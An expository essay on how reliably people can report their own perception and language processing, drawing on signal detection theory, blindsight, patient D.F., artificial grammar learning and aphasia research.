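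Ben denies seeing most of the lights. But when the experimenter shows a light in one of two intervals and asks which one, Ben only has to choose the interval with more evidence, and he does as well as Anna. Someone who knew only that Ben usually said "no" and usually chose correctly might think he had blindsight.

To measure bias, researchers also need trials on which nothing appears. If H is the proportion of "yes" answers when there is a light, F is the proportion when there is none, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations, then

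d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A value of c above zero means that the person leans towards "no". Anna's is 0 and Ben's is 2.

### Missing something in plain view

People with normal sight often fail to report an obvious but unexpected object while concentrating on something else, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video do not report a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Experimenters usually ask whether people noticed anything unusual, and take "no" to mean that they did not see the object at all.

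In the first experiment of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), 374 people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near one side of the display. Afterwards, 107 people (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of these people, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

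This result is modestly better than chance. It is what we would expect if about 27% of the 107 people had known the answer and the rest had guessed. Many of them could therefore have seen nothing, or the above-chance average could have come entirely from people who had been unsure whether to say "no". To check the second possibility, Nartker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,296 people and asked how confident they were. The 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34, equivalent to about 60% correct.

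To find out whether people were being cautious, the experimenters also had to question some who had been shown nothing extra. In their largest experiment, 8,069 people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display. For three-quarters of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the display over five seconds. Of those people, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those shown only the squares. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and a bias (c) of 0.45 towards answering "no". With the same sensitivity and no bias, 84% would have reported the shape. On this model, caution explains a little under half of the denials.

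People might be cautious about reporting something because they are unsure what they saw or doubt that it counts as unusual. They may also worry that saying they noticed it would suggest they had neglected the counting.

People who said they had not noticed the shape could still judge its colour and outline slightly better than chance, at the equivalent of about 52% and 55% correct, but they could not say which side it had been on. Each person can be surprised by the object only once, so the experimenters had to pool everyone's answers as if they came from one person. The results therefore do not show how much any individual saw.

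Nartker and colleagues, who include Phillips, tentatively conclude that people probably had some faint awareness of the objects. A positive c shows that people were biased towards saying "no", and their correct answers show that they had some information about the objects, but neither measures what they experienced. The experiments do show that "I didn't notice anything" is poor evidence that a person took in nothing.

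### Does blindsight involve awareness?

G.Y. was at least as cautious as Ben in the example. Phillips cites Azzopardi and Cowey, who measured G.Y.'s criterion, c, at around 2 when he had to say whether something was there and near 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, this difference was enough to explain why he did so much better at choosing between intervals than at saying whether something was there.

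If patients have weak experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing, rewording the question should change their answers. Stoerig and Barth (2001) flashed a bright white patch at many places in G.Y.'s blind area. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the same area.

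Phillips also draws on what patients say. G.Y. compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". He could often tell red from green in his blind area. He reported no sensation of colour, but said that red gave him a stronger feeling. When the experimenters uncovered the coloured patch slowly, to avoid any sudden change, he could no longer tell the colours apart. D.B. was similarly limited, and could distinguish an X from an O, but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. Phillips concludes that these patients see no shapes or colours, but notice that something in one place stands out. Because this is so unlike ordinary sight, it is unsurprising that they often answer "no" when asked whether they see anything.

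In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli but doubt that this awareness explains the correct answers, because sensing that something happened does not tell a person which way a stimulus moved. (G.Y.'s remark about red and green suggests that a vague feeling can sometimes be enough, if it is stronger for one option than the other.) They also suggest that patients may learn to detect a stimulus indirectly, for instance by noticing that their eyes have moved. G.Y. could then truthfully say he was aware of something without having seen it.

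Their main evidence comes from an experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2011), who weakened the stimuli on G.Y.'s good side until he did equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so caution alone doesn't explain this difference. But his bets on the blind side were less closely related to whether he was right. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall on that side, but to be less able to tell which answers were correct.

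Phillips replies that people can do equally well at a task while having different experiences. A colour-blind driver and a driver with normal vision can both tell when a traffic light means stop, but one may go by its position and the other by its colour. If G.Y.'s experience on his blind side hardly resembled sight, he could reasonably have used a stricter criterion there.

The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Michel and Lau think the brain may have a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which a signal produces no experience at all. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, and people do not then see faint elephants. If G.Y.'s brain damage left most signals from the blind side below this level, he would say "no" as often as a cautious person with weak experiences, but his answers would be accurate. Researchers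 cannot distinguish these possibilities by counting "yes" and "no" answers. Phillips prefers his own account because it needs only one kind of criterion, and because a change of wording seems more likely to affect what people are willing to say than what they experience.

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by giving patients more options than "seen" and "not seen". One patient, S.L., chose between no experience, a weak experience, an almost clear one and a clear one. She reported a weak experience on many of the trials that she would otherwise have called guesses, and when she reported no experience, her answers were no better than chance. This seems to support Phillips. But in four of the five tasks, as Michel and Lau note, she was at chance and still reported awareness on more than half of the trials, so whatever she was aware of in those tasks did not help her answer.

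*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) found that all eight of its patients with blindness caused by brain damage sometimes reported sensations in the blind area. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials. The other four did so less often, and in some cases had moved their eyes to look straight at the stimulus. So patients who report seeing nothing may still have some awareness of the stimulus, and those who report a sensation may not have seen it in the blind area. Cautious reporting explains part of blindsight, and perhaps nearly all of it for moving stimuli. Nobody has yet shown that it explains the cases in which patients can tell two things apart but seem unaware of any difference.

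### Patient D.F.

A woman known as D.F. provides better evidence that people can use visual information without having conscious access to it. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a faulty water heater nearly killed her and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise things by their shape. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (2014) that she could still see colours and textures, but could not tell a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area.

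David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues placed the patient D.F. in front of an upright disc with a large slot and varied the slot's angle. She could not describe the angle, or match it by turning a card in her hand while keeping her arm still. But she posted the card through the slot accurately when asked, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved. She also opened her finger and thumb by a suitable amount when reaching for blocks of different widths, although she could not use them to show a block's width when she was not reaching for it.

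Caution cannot explain these failures. D.F. only had to give her best estimate of the blocks' widths, not decide whether she had seen enough to say "yes", and her estimates were unrelated to the true widths. Somebody like Ben, with good information and a strict criterion, would have done well. A lack of words cannot explain the failures either, because she also failed when she could answer with her hand.

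Milner and Goodale explained D.F.'s case by dividing the visual system beyond V1 into two pathways. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and supports recognition, memory and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, and guides movements as they happen. Brain scans show that she has lost an area of the ventral stream that is important for recognising objects, but a dorsal area involved in grasping still becomes active when she picks things up.

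Some patients with damage to the dorsal stream have roughly the opposite problem, called optic ataxia. One of them, R.V., could tell pebble-like shapes apart, but she put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up, so they often slipped from her hand. D.F. could grasp the same shapes but could not tell them apart.

D.F.'s skill has limits. In one experiment, she saw a block, waited two seconds after it had gone and then reached as if it were still there. She no longer matched her grip to its width, although people with normal vision can do so after 30 seconds. She had no trouble pretending to pick up an orange or a strawberry, which she could remember from before her accident. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) also reports that when she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time. When she failed,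 she was usually about 90° out, as if she had lined the object up with the wrong bar of the T. Milner thinks the dorsal stream can guide simple movements towards visible objects on its own, but needs help from the ventral stream when the shape is complicated or the object has gone.

### Doubts about the two pathways

The contrast between D.F. and patients with optic ataxia is less sharp than it first appeared. D.F. also has damage in her dorsal stream, and reaches badly for things she is not looking at directly. Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new volunteers and found that she had been slightly worse than normal at posting the card and at choosing where to grip the pebble-like shapes. Her perceptual judgements were still far worse than her movements.

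Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh (2017), in *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory*, argue that the double dissociation can no longer be defended. Patients with optic ataxia have most difficulty reaching for objects away from the centre of their gaze, and for a long time researchers did not test their perception under the same conditions as their movements. Rossetti and colleagues also think that the contrast between perception and action applies only to simple, automatic parts of a movement, and point out that the two pathways have many connections. Milner accepts that the pathways exchange information, and describes several tasks that require this.

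Thomas Schenk's *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012) challenges more directly the claim that D.F. uses visual information about size. D.F. saw a block in a mirror and reached for the place where it appeared to be, but there was nothing there to touch. Under these conditions, she stopped adjusting her grip to the block's width. Schenk concluded that she had depended on touch to correct her movements from one trial to the next. Whitwell and colleagues reply that anyone who reaches for an object that is not there is only pretending to grasp it, and that people with normal vision also move differently in this situation. When the block in the mirror varied in width but the hidden object D.F. grasped was always the same size, she still adjusted her grip to the block she saw, even though she could not have learned its width by touch.

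An earlier proposal by Schenk is harder to dismiss. *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* (Schenk, 2006) reported that D.F. did well in both perceptual and movement tasks when she needed to know where something was relative to her hand, but badly when she needed to know how the parts of a scene related to one another. If she grasps a block by directing her finger to one edge and her thumb to the other, she may never use its width as such. A question about width would then fail Shanks and St. John's information criterion, because width would not be the information that controls her hand.

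Even on Schenk's account, D.F. lacks ordinary access to the information she needs to judge width. The positions of the two edges determine the width, but she cannot use them to state it or show it with her fingers. The dispute is about what information guides her hand and which parts of the brain supply it. She cannot report the width whether or not there are two separate visual pathways.

### Mistakes about experience itself

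D.F. knows she has trouble with shapes. But people can also be confidently wrong about their own visual experience, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this is common. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he asks readers to look at a desk and consider how much of it appears clear at any one moment. Most people he has asked thought a wide area was clear, perhaps a square foot. But people see fine detail only with the fovea, which covers a much smaller area.

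In a test from Dennett, readers can take a playing card without looking at it, stare straight ahead, and move the card slowly inwards from the edge of their vision until they can name it. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre they have to bring it. This shows that they overestimate what they can see, but they may still be right about how things look to them. The brain might use background knowledge to make the whole scene look sharp, even if the eyes cannot supply the detail.

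Schwitzgebel doubts that people see a whole scene clearly at once. He suspects that they glance at a stapler to check whether it looks clear, find that it does, do the same with a pen, and conclude that everything was clear all along. When he asks people to think about one part of a scene while looking elsewhere, most decide that only a tiny, moving area is clear and that they were wrong before.

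These were informal conversations, and Schwitzgebel admits that he might have influenced people's answers. But his argument holds even if the second opinion is wrong, because the two descriptions are too different to both be true of the same experience, and people reached both by sincere, unhurried reflection. If reflecting in a new way changed the experience, each description could have been true when the person gave it, but people would then have failed to notice a large change in their own vision, and their reports would reveal little about what they see when they are not reflecting on it.

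He finds similar disagreement about thought. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, apart from mental images, inner speech and feelings. At the end, seventeen said it did and eight disagreed. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own everyday experience.

Schwitzgebel concludes from such cases that people are poor judges of their current experience in general. This goes further than his evidence, since he chose difficult questions. He concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about a severe pain or a bright red object straight ahead, but replies that optimists about introspection are also selective, choosing easy examples. His cases do show that people can be wrong about both the fine details of experience and its broad features, such as how much of a scene looks clear.

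Some blind people could tell from echoes that they were approaching a wall, but many believed that they felt it as a slight pressure on the face. The ability became known as "facial vision". Supa, Cotzin and Dallenbach (1944) tested it with two blind people and two sighted people in blindfolds, who walked towards an obstacle and tried to stop just short of it. They could still do this with thick cloth over their faces, but when they plugged their ears they walked into it. They could also judge the approach from another room, by listening through headphones to the footsteps of an experimenter walking towards the obstacle.

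The ear plugs showed that the information came from hearing, but not what the walkers had experienced. Perhaps the echoes produced a feeling of pressure on the face, and the walkers who reported it were wrong only about its cause. Or perhaps they heard the echoes change and mistook this for touch, in which case they were wrong about the experience itself. Caution in reporting can't explain either mistake, because people who believed in facial vision readily said how they sensed the wall and named the wrong sense.

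## Speaking and judging grammar without knowing the rules

Speakers usually know roughly what they mean to say, and they hear the words they produce, but they can report very little of what happens in between. Most theories divide speaking into stages. Suppose a woman sees a cat on the roof and wants to tell her neighbour. She starts with a message, which need not yet be in words. She chooses words to express it, such as "cat" instead of "kitten" or "animal", and puts them in order with the right grammatical endings. Then she retrieves the sounds of each word and moves her jaw, lips, tongue and vocal cords to produce them.

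The psychologist Willem Levelt developed the best-known version of this account. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor*, recounts that Levelt rejected a rival theory of how people catch their own speech errors partly because it required speakers to inspect the intermediate stages, which he thought they could not access.

One of these stages becomes noticeable when it fails. Someone asked to name the instrument that sailors used to measure the height of the sun above the horizon may be certain that they know the word but unable to produce it, which psychologists call a tip-of-the-tongue state. People in this state know the meaning, and often the first letter or the number of syllables, so choosing a word and retrieving its sounds seem to be separate steps. They can tell that the search has stalled, but they cannot describe the search itself. If "sextant" comes to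 mind a minute later, they cannot say why.

Slips of the tongue reveal some of the preparation behind speech. *Auditory feedback of one’s own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) cites a speaker who said "John dropped his cuff of coffee". The f belongs to "coffee", so the speaker must have begun preparing that word before finishing "cup". Researchers long relied mainly on errors like this to work out the stages of speech production. The boundaries between these stages may be less clear than the theories suggest, because during a slip the muscles often start to make both the intended sound and the wrong one.

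Speakers can feel their mouths moving, but they cannot report the commands that control the movement. In one model that Nozari describes, the brain activates a stored set of movements for each word, along with targets for how the word should sound and how it should feel in the mouth. If what the speaker then hears or feels doesn't match these targets, the brain makes a correction. When people hear their own voice through headphones with the pitch or vowels altered, they shift their speech in the opposite direction. According to Lind and colleagues, people find this very difficult to stop, even when told to.

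### Three ways to say a plural

English speakers write most plurals with an s, but they pronounce it in three ways. "Cats" ends in an s sound, "dogs" in a z sound, and "horses" in an extra syllable, roughly "iz". Few people have noticed this, and fewer can say what determines the pronunciation.

| Last sound of the singular | Ending | Real word | Invented word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hissing or buzzing sound: s, z, sh, ch, j | "iz" | horses | tasses |
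| Any other sound made without vibrating the vocal cords: p, t, k, f, th as in "myth" | s | cats | blicks |
| Anything else, including all vowels | z | dogs | wugs |

(Readers can feel the difference by putting a finger on their throat while saying "sss" and then "zzz".)

Young children can form plurals of words they have never heard, so people don't just memorise the plural of every noun they know. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two...". Most said "wugs", pronouncing the s as a z. But their knowledge was incomplete. Most could say "glasses", but far fewer could turn the invented word "tass" into "tasses", so they had probably memorised "glasses" as a whole.

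Adults extend the pattern even to sounds that most English words lack. People who pronounce the end of "Bach" in the German way, with a rough sound at the back of the mouth, say "two Bachs" with an s, because the rough sound is made without vibrating the vocal cords. Nobody taught them this, and they do not have to think about it.

### Verdicts without rules

People can also tell whether a sentence sounds right without knowing why. Linguists call these verdicts acceptability judgements and use them as evidence for rules that speakers cannot state.

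For example, English speakers often shorten "he is" to "he's". But while "She is taller than he is" sounds fine, "She is taller than he's" does not. A linguist might guess that speakers never shorten "is" at the end of a sentence. But "I wonder where he's today" also sounds wrong, even though another word follows, while "I think he's in Paris today" sounds fine. In both bad sentences, something is missing just after "is". In the first, the listener has to supply "tall". In the second, the missing part is the place, which the speaker has asked about with "where" at the start of the clause. A better rule is therefore that speakers do not shorten "is" just before a gap, though further examples could show that this rule needs changing too.

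Native speakers can easily tell whether each example in this argument is grammatical, but they have to work out the rule by comparing the examples, as a foreigner would. Unlike the foreigner, they can also judge as many new examples as they like.

People's judgments of sentences depend on more than grammar. Most people accept "The mouse the cat caught escaped" but reject "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", which uses the same construction twice. The usual explanation is that the second sentence overloads memory. A sentence that breaks a rule and one that is too hard to follow can both just sound wrong, so linguists need to make many comparisons to find the cause.

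### Learning an invented grammar

It is hard to study how people acquire this kind of knowledge in their own language, because they have heard it since birth. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber instead used an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows with a letter on each arrow. Anyone who follows the arrows from the entrance to an exit, writing down the letters on the way, produces a "grammatical" string such as MVT, MTTV or VXVRXR.

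Reber's participants memorised some of these strings and then sorted 44 new ones according to whether they followed the rules. They got 79% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could not state the rules, and Reber concluded that they had learned them unconsciously.

Shanks and St. John proposed that the participants could not state the rules because they had never learned them. On their account, the participants had learned pieces of strings, such as common pairs of letters. This would be enough to judge strings fairly well, since an ungrammatical string usually contains an unfamiliar pair. If so, asking about rules would fail the information criterion, because rules did not guide the participants' answers.

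Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) gave people strings of letters that followed a set of rules, then asked them to recognise pairs of letters. Of the 25 pairs that had appeared in the strings, people rated only three as less familiar than any new pair. They were also good at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair, but much worse at rejecting strings made of legal pairs in an illegal order. Someone who knew the full rules should have rejected both kinds.

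People could also identify much more than they could state. Dienes and colleagues (1991) showed participants the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which of five letters could come next. The participants' choices revealed more than their free descriptions did, and closely matched the knowledge they used to sort whole strings. When Reber and Allen (1978) asked participants to justify each decision, the participants gave a reason for 821 of 2,000 decisions, most often that a pair of letters was or was not allowed. Much of the knowledge that had looked unconscious was therefore available to people when they were asked the right question.

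Still, someone could pick the right letter because it feels familiar, without knowing why. Reber and colleagues objected that unconscious knowledge could influence forced choices in this way. Shanks and St. John thought this unlikely when people had plenty of time to reflect, but admitted that this was a strong assumption. If only verbal reports count as evidence of awareness, however, the test of awareness will always be less sensitive than the sorting task, and the dispute cannot be settled.

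Confidence ratings seem to favour Reber. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people got 65% right when they said they were literally guessing, and their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy. But the statistics imply that only ten people took part in this comparison, and their scores varied widely. Shanks and St. John add that people are bad at judging how accurate guessing would be, so they may say "guess" when they have a weak but conscious hunch.

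Evidence from amnesia is harder to explain as a difference in how sensitive the tests are. Knowlton and colleagues (1992) found that patients with amnesia sorted new strings as well as other people did, but were very poor at recognising the strings they had studied. Shanks and St. John accepted that these patients had impaired memory for past events, but pointed out that this does not show they were unaware of the patterns while learning.

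Knowing pieces of strings does not explain everything either. Altmann and colleagues trained people on strings of letters, then tested them on sequences of musical tones that followed the same diagram. People did about 5% better than they would have without the training, though none of the letter pairs from training could appear in the tones. They must have learned something more abstract, perhaps only that the first two items are never the same. They might well have been able to report something so simple if anyone had asked.

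Whether people learn rules or pieces remains an open question. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* notes credible demonstrations on both sides, and says that Reber's kind of grammar is a poor test because the permitted pairs and triplets of letters capture most of its structure.

### Rules stored as connection strengths

A deeper reason people cannot report such rules may be that their brains do not store them as rules. Dienes (1992) showed how this could work with a neural network, a computer model made of simple connected units. His network had 30 units, one for each of five letters in each of six positions. The strength of each connection set how much activity in one unit raised or lowered activity in another.

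When the network received a string, it tried to reproduce it. Let a<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the string contains the letter and position that unit i represents, and 0 if not. Let o<sub>i</sub> be the network's own output for that unit. After each string, the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i changed by

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η(a<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)a<sub>j</sub>,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose that strings starting with M often have T in second place. If the network sees an M and predicts the T too weakly, the connection between them becomes stronger. After training, the network reproduced grammatical strings with little error and ungrammatical ones with more, so the size of the error served as its verdict. It ranked new strings much as people did, though nothing in it stated a rule.

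Shanks and St. John took the idea that people are conscious of mental states but not of processes, and applied it to models like this. In a network, the states are the activity of the units. The connection strengths last much longer but are not states in this sense, so a person could never report a rule stored only as connection strengths. Shanks and St. John emphasised a different consequence, that learners are fully aware of each string and should become more aware of the patterns as the connections grow stronger.

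This argument weakens Reber's conclusion that people unconsciously possess the rules. If the network is a good model, the rules exist only in the experimenter's diagram, and a learner who says "it looked familiar" has given a complete and accurate report. But the argument does not weaken the claim that people have implicit knowledge, because the connection strengths carry information about the grammar and determine the learner's answers, and the learner cannot say what they are.

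Better questions may not help a learner state a grammatical rule. A hint can help someone recall a word on the tip of their tongue because the word is stored in memory, but it can't retrieve a rule that exists only as a pattern across hundreds of connections. The learner would have to do what a linguist does and look for the rule in a large number of judgments about which sentences are grammatical.

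People who deliberately look for rules find some they can state, but these are often wrong. When Reber and colleagues (1980) explained in advance how such grammars work, people tended to repeat the same mistakes, as if they were applying an incorrect rule. Whether the brain stores English grammar in connection strengths alone is a separate question, since real languages are far more complicated than strings of five letters.

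### Hearing a word one did not say

If speakers cannot observe the stages of speech, they may rely on hearing themselves to know what they have said. In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested this by having people say one word while hearing themselves say another.

The 78 Swedish participants did a Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in when the word itself names a different colour. They wore sound-isolating headphones that played their own voice back to them. During the test, the experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). On four of the 250 trials, when a participant correctly said one of these words, the headphones played the recording of the other, and the question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

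The researchers excluded every trial after a participant first noticed a switch, which left 155 trials. People noticed 32% of the switches when the timing was accurate to within a few hundredths of a second, and about 55% when it was less accurate. On the 91 trials where they did not notice the switch, they responded as follows.

| Response | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had said the inserted word | 35 | 38.5% |
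| Corrected themselves, for example "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gave the word they had really said, but later explained that they were correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
| Unclear | 14 | 15.4% |

Lind and colleagues count the first three rows as cases in which people took the inserted word for their own. These rows make up 85% of the unnoticed switches and about half of the 155 trials. The third row is the weakest evidence because it depends on what people remembered in an interview after the test. Without it, people accepted the inserted word on 50 trials, or about a third. This is still striking, since people repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time after ordinary trials.

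Critics objected that people detected 73% of the switches if the excluded trials are counted. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that people who have caught one switch start listening for others, which they would not do in ordinary conversation. Counting only each person's first switch avoids this problem and gives a detection rate of 38%. The reply is convincing on this point, but the experiment then shows only what speakers notice when they suspect nothing, and they may be able to notice more.

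The critics also argued that the recording might have acted as a distraction, and that a stranger's voice could have had the same effect. Lind and colleagues had not tested this, but said they would be happy to conclude that speakers use any plausible voice as evidence of what they have said. A later paper, *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation*, gives this some support. It describes an experiment in which people spoke while hearing a stranger say the same thing at the same time. Half of them felt to some extent that the voice was theirs or that they were controlling it, but the average ratings were close to neutral.

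A third objection was that the Stroop test is demanding and leaves people little attention for their own speech. Lind and colleagues thought the test made it unusually easy for people to check what they had said, because each trial had one correct answer, which they had just seen on the screen. However, the researchers had also chosen conditions that favoured the illusion, since the two Swedish words sound alike and both were plausible answers. They expected that people asked to name a picture of a cat would not believe they had said "mat".

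The same group, known for experiments in which people defend choices they did not make, suggests more broadly from these results that speakers often start with only a rough idea of their message and discover exactly what they mean partly by listening to themselves. The group borrows Dennett's idea that speakers begin without a finished message and several possible wordings compete until one wins.

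The experiment leaves open whether speakers have a clear message in mind before they speak. Someone who hears "green" and says "I mean grey" has a false belief about the word they said, but still knows which word they wanted. The same is true of those who answered "grey" to correct a mistake they had not made. But the colour had just been on the screen, so these people might have worked out afterwards what they must have meant, and their corrections do not prove that they had a clear message in advance. Researchers would have to switch words in ordinary conversation, where speakers could not work out the intended word from a screen, but the method works only when researchers know beforehand what a person is going to say.

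## What aphasia shows about access to one's own speech

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Some people with aphasia talk fluently but make no sense, and seem not to notice. Others hear their mistakes and repeatedly try to correct them. Many report that they can say a word in their head but not aloud. Researchers have used these differences to study how speakers find out what they have said, and whether people can report accurately on words they say only in their head.

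Clinicians classify aphasia mainly by how fluently people speak, how well they understand others and whether they can repeat what they hear.

| Type | Speech | Understanding | Awareness of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | Slow and effortful, in short phrases that often lack small grammatical words | Fairly good, but worse for complicated sentences | Usually aware |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, but full of wrong words and empty ones such as "thing" | Poor | Often unaware |
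| Conduction | Fluent, with wrong sounds in words and great difficulty repeating | Fairly good | Usually aware, with many attempts at correction |
| Anomic | Fluent, but with trouble finding words, especially names of things | Good | Usually aware |

These are typical patterns, but many people do not fit neatly into one type. Almost everyone with aphasia has some trouble with both speaking and understanding.

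Someone with conduction aphasia who wants to say "pencil" might say "tencil", then "pentil", then "pencil". Neurologists call this *conduite d'approche*. The speaker recognises the first two attempts as wrong, so they must have some idea of how the word should sound, even though they cannot say it at will.

People with Wernicke's aphasia may talk at length without appearing to realise that nobody can follow them. This unawareness is a form of anosognosia, like the unawareness of blindness in Anton syndrome. The traditional explanation is that they miss their errors because they understand their own speech no better than other people's. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, points out that conduction aphasia also fits this explanation, since people with it understand speech fairly well and do notice their errors.

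Poor understanding is probably not the only reason people with aphasia miss their own speech errors. Wadams, Suting and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Metacognitive Treatment in Acquired Brain Injury and Its Applicability to Aphasia* that people who speak haltingly may also lack awareness of their errors, because noticing them takes attention and self-control, which depend on the frontal lobes.

### Catching errors by listening

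Willem Levelt, whose account of the stages of speaking the previous section described, proposed that people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand others. Nozari quotes his remark that controlling one's own speech is "like attending to somebody else's talk". In Roelofs's version of the theory, a person naming a picture of a cat goes through these steps:

1. The speaker recognises the cat, selects the word "cat" and retrieves its sounds.
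2. Before the mouth moves, the planned syllables also enter the comprehension system. This is the internal loop.
3. The speaker says the word and hears it, so it enters the comprehension system again through the ears. This is the external loop.
4. A further process compares the word that the comprehension system has recognised with the one the speaker meant to say. If they differ, the speaker can stop and correct the error.

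There is good evidence that people check words before saying them. Speakers sometimes break off within 100 to 150 ms of starting an error, which is too soon for them to have heard it. They also catch errors when loud noise drowns out their voice. In an experiment by Motley, Camden and Baars, people sometimes swapped the first sounds of two words, turning "mad back" into "bad mack". They made fewer swaps when the result would have been obscene, as with "hit shed", but skin measurements showed a stronger emotional response to these pairs. They had apparently detected the obscene phrase and suppressed it.

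Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt tested whether this internal check uses the comprehension system. How quickly people recognise a spoken word depends on its uniqueness point, the sound at which it first differs from every other word in the language. The experimenters showed people pictures and asked them to name each one silently and press a button if the name contained a particular sound. People's speed depended on how far the sound was from the uniqueness point, as if they were listening to the word. The uniqueness point had no effect on how quickly they named the pictures aloud.

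A critic might accept this result and still doubt that people listen to their inner speech while they are talking. If they did, the comprehension system would receive each word twice in quick succession, yet speakers do not notice an echo. Roelofs replies that the internal loop carries only an abstract plan of the word, without the detail of a real voice. He also cites an experiment in which people could check a word in their heads for a particular sound while counting aloud.

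### Catching errors by conflict

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed a rival account in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (2011), in which speakers can detect an error from the process of choosing a word, without listening to the result.

The picture of a cat activates features such as "animal" and "meows", and these activate the words that share them. "Cat" becomes very active and "dog" somewhat active. After a fixed time, the most active word is selected. The sounds of the word are then selected in the same way. Conflict measures how close the competition was at each stage. It is high when a₁ − a₂, the difference in activation between the two strongest candidates, is small.

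Suppose a speaker means to say "cat", and activation reaches 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" (the figures are only illustrative). The difference is 0.6, so conflict is low and the speaker says "cat" with no warning. On another occasion, random variation leaves "dog" at 0.52 and "cat" at 0.50. The speaker says "dog", but the difference is only 0.02, so conflict is high. Errors are more likely when the difference is this small, so high conflict serves as a warning that something has probably gone wrong.

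Brain damage can make this warning useless. If the connections between features and words are weak, random variation has more influence, and contests are often close even when the right word wins, so high conflict no longer distinguishes errors from correct answers. The theory therefore predicts that people with weak connections between meanings and words will fail to notice their errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", and that people with weak connections between words and sounds will miss errors of sound, such as "hat" for "cat".

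On Levelt's theory, speakers discover what they have said much as a listener would, except that they can also check the plan before they speak. Nozari's theory gives them a warning that no listener could have, but it does not tell them which word they should have said. On both theories, people can catch an error without knowing how they came to make it.

Theorists also disagree about how much of this checking is conscious. Levelt thought people hardly ever correct themselves "without a touch of awareness", and Nozari takes conscious, deliberate checking to be central to Levelt's theory. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, replies that the theory requires only that the comprehension system does the checking.

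### Which errors do patients notice?

If people catch errors by understanding their own speech, those who understand speech badly should miss more errors. Nozari found no significant correlation between comprehension and error detection in a sample of people with aphasia, but error detection was strongly related to the model's estimates of their production skills. As the conflict theory predicts, people with weaker connections between meanings and words missed more errors of meaning, and those with weaker connections between words and sounds missed more errors of sound. Nickels and Howard had also found no correlation between comprehension and error detection, but Dean and colleagues found one among 48 stroke survivors.

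Two cases suggest that understanding speech and noticing one's own speech errors are completely separate abilities. One woman understood speech poorly and could not recognise everyday sounds, such as typing or a cow mooing, yet she noticed nearly all the sound errors in her own speech. Another patient understood speech well but was poor at noticing his own errors. Therapy made him better at noticing them but not at naming things.

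Roelofs argues that Levelt's theory can explain both cases. The woman's damage affected the route through her ears, but her planned words could still enter the comprehension system through the internal loop. She could also look at items and pick out those whose names rhymed, which suggests her inner speech had survived. The man may have understood his own words but been unable to compare them with what he had meant to say.

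He also questions whether Nozari's results concern internal checking. Patients who said "dog... no" had already spoken, so they might have heard the mistake. The conflict theory allows that people use comprehension to catch errors they hear.

These are reasonable replies, but they make Levelt's theory harder to test. If the internal loop, the external loop and the comparison can each fail separately, the theory fits almost any combination of good and bad comprehension with good and bad error detection. Researchers would need a separate measure of each part, like the rhyming test for the woman's internal loop. It is also puzzling that she ignored her errors of meaning. If her planned words still reached the comprehension system, she should have been able to notice that "dog" was the wrong animal.

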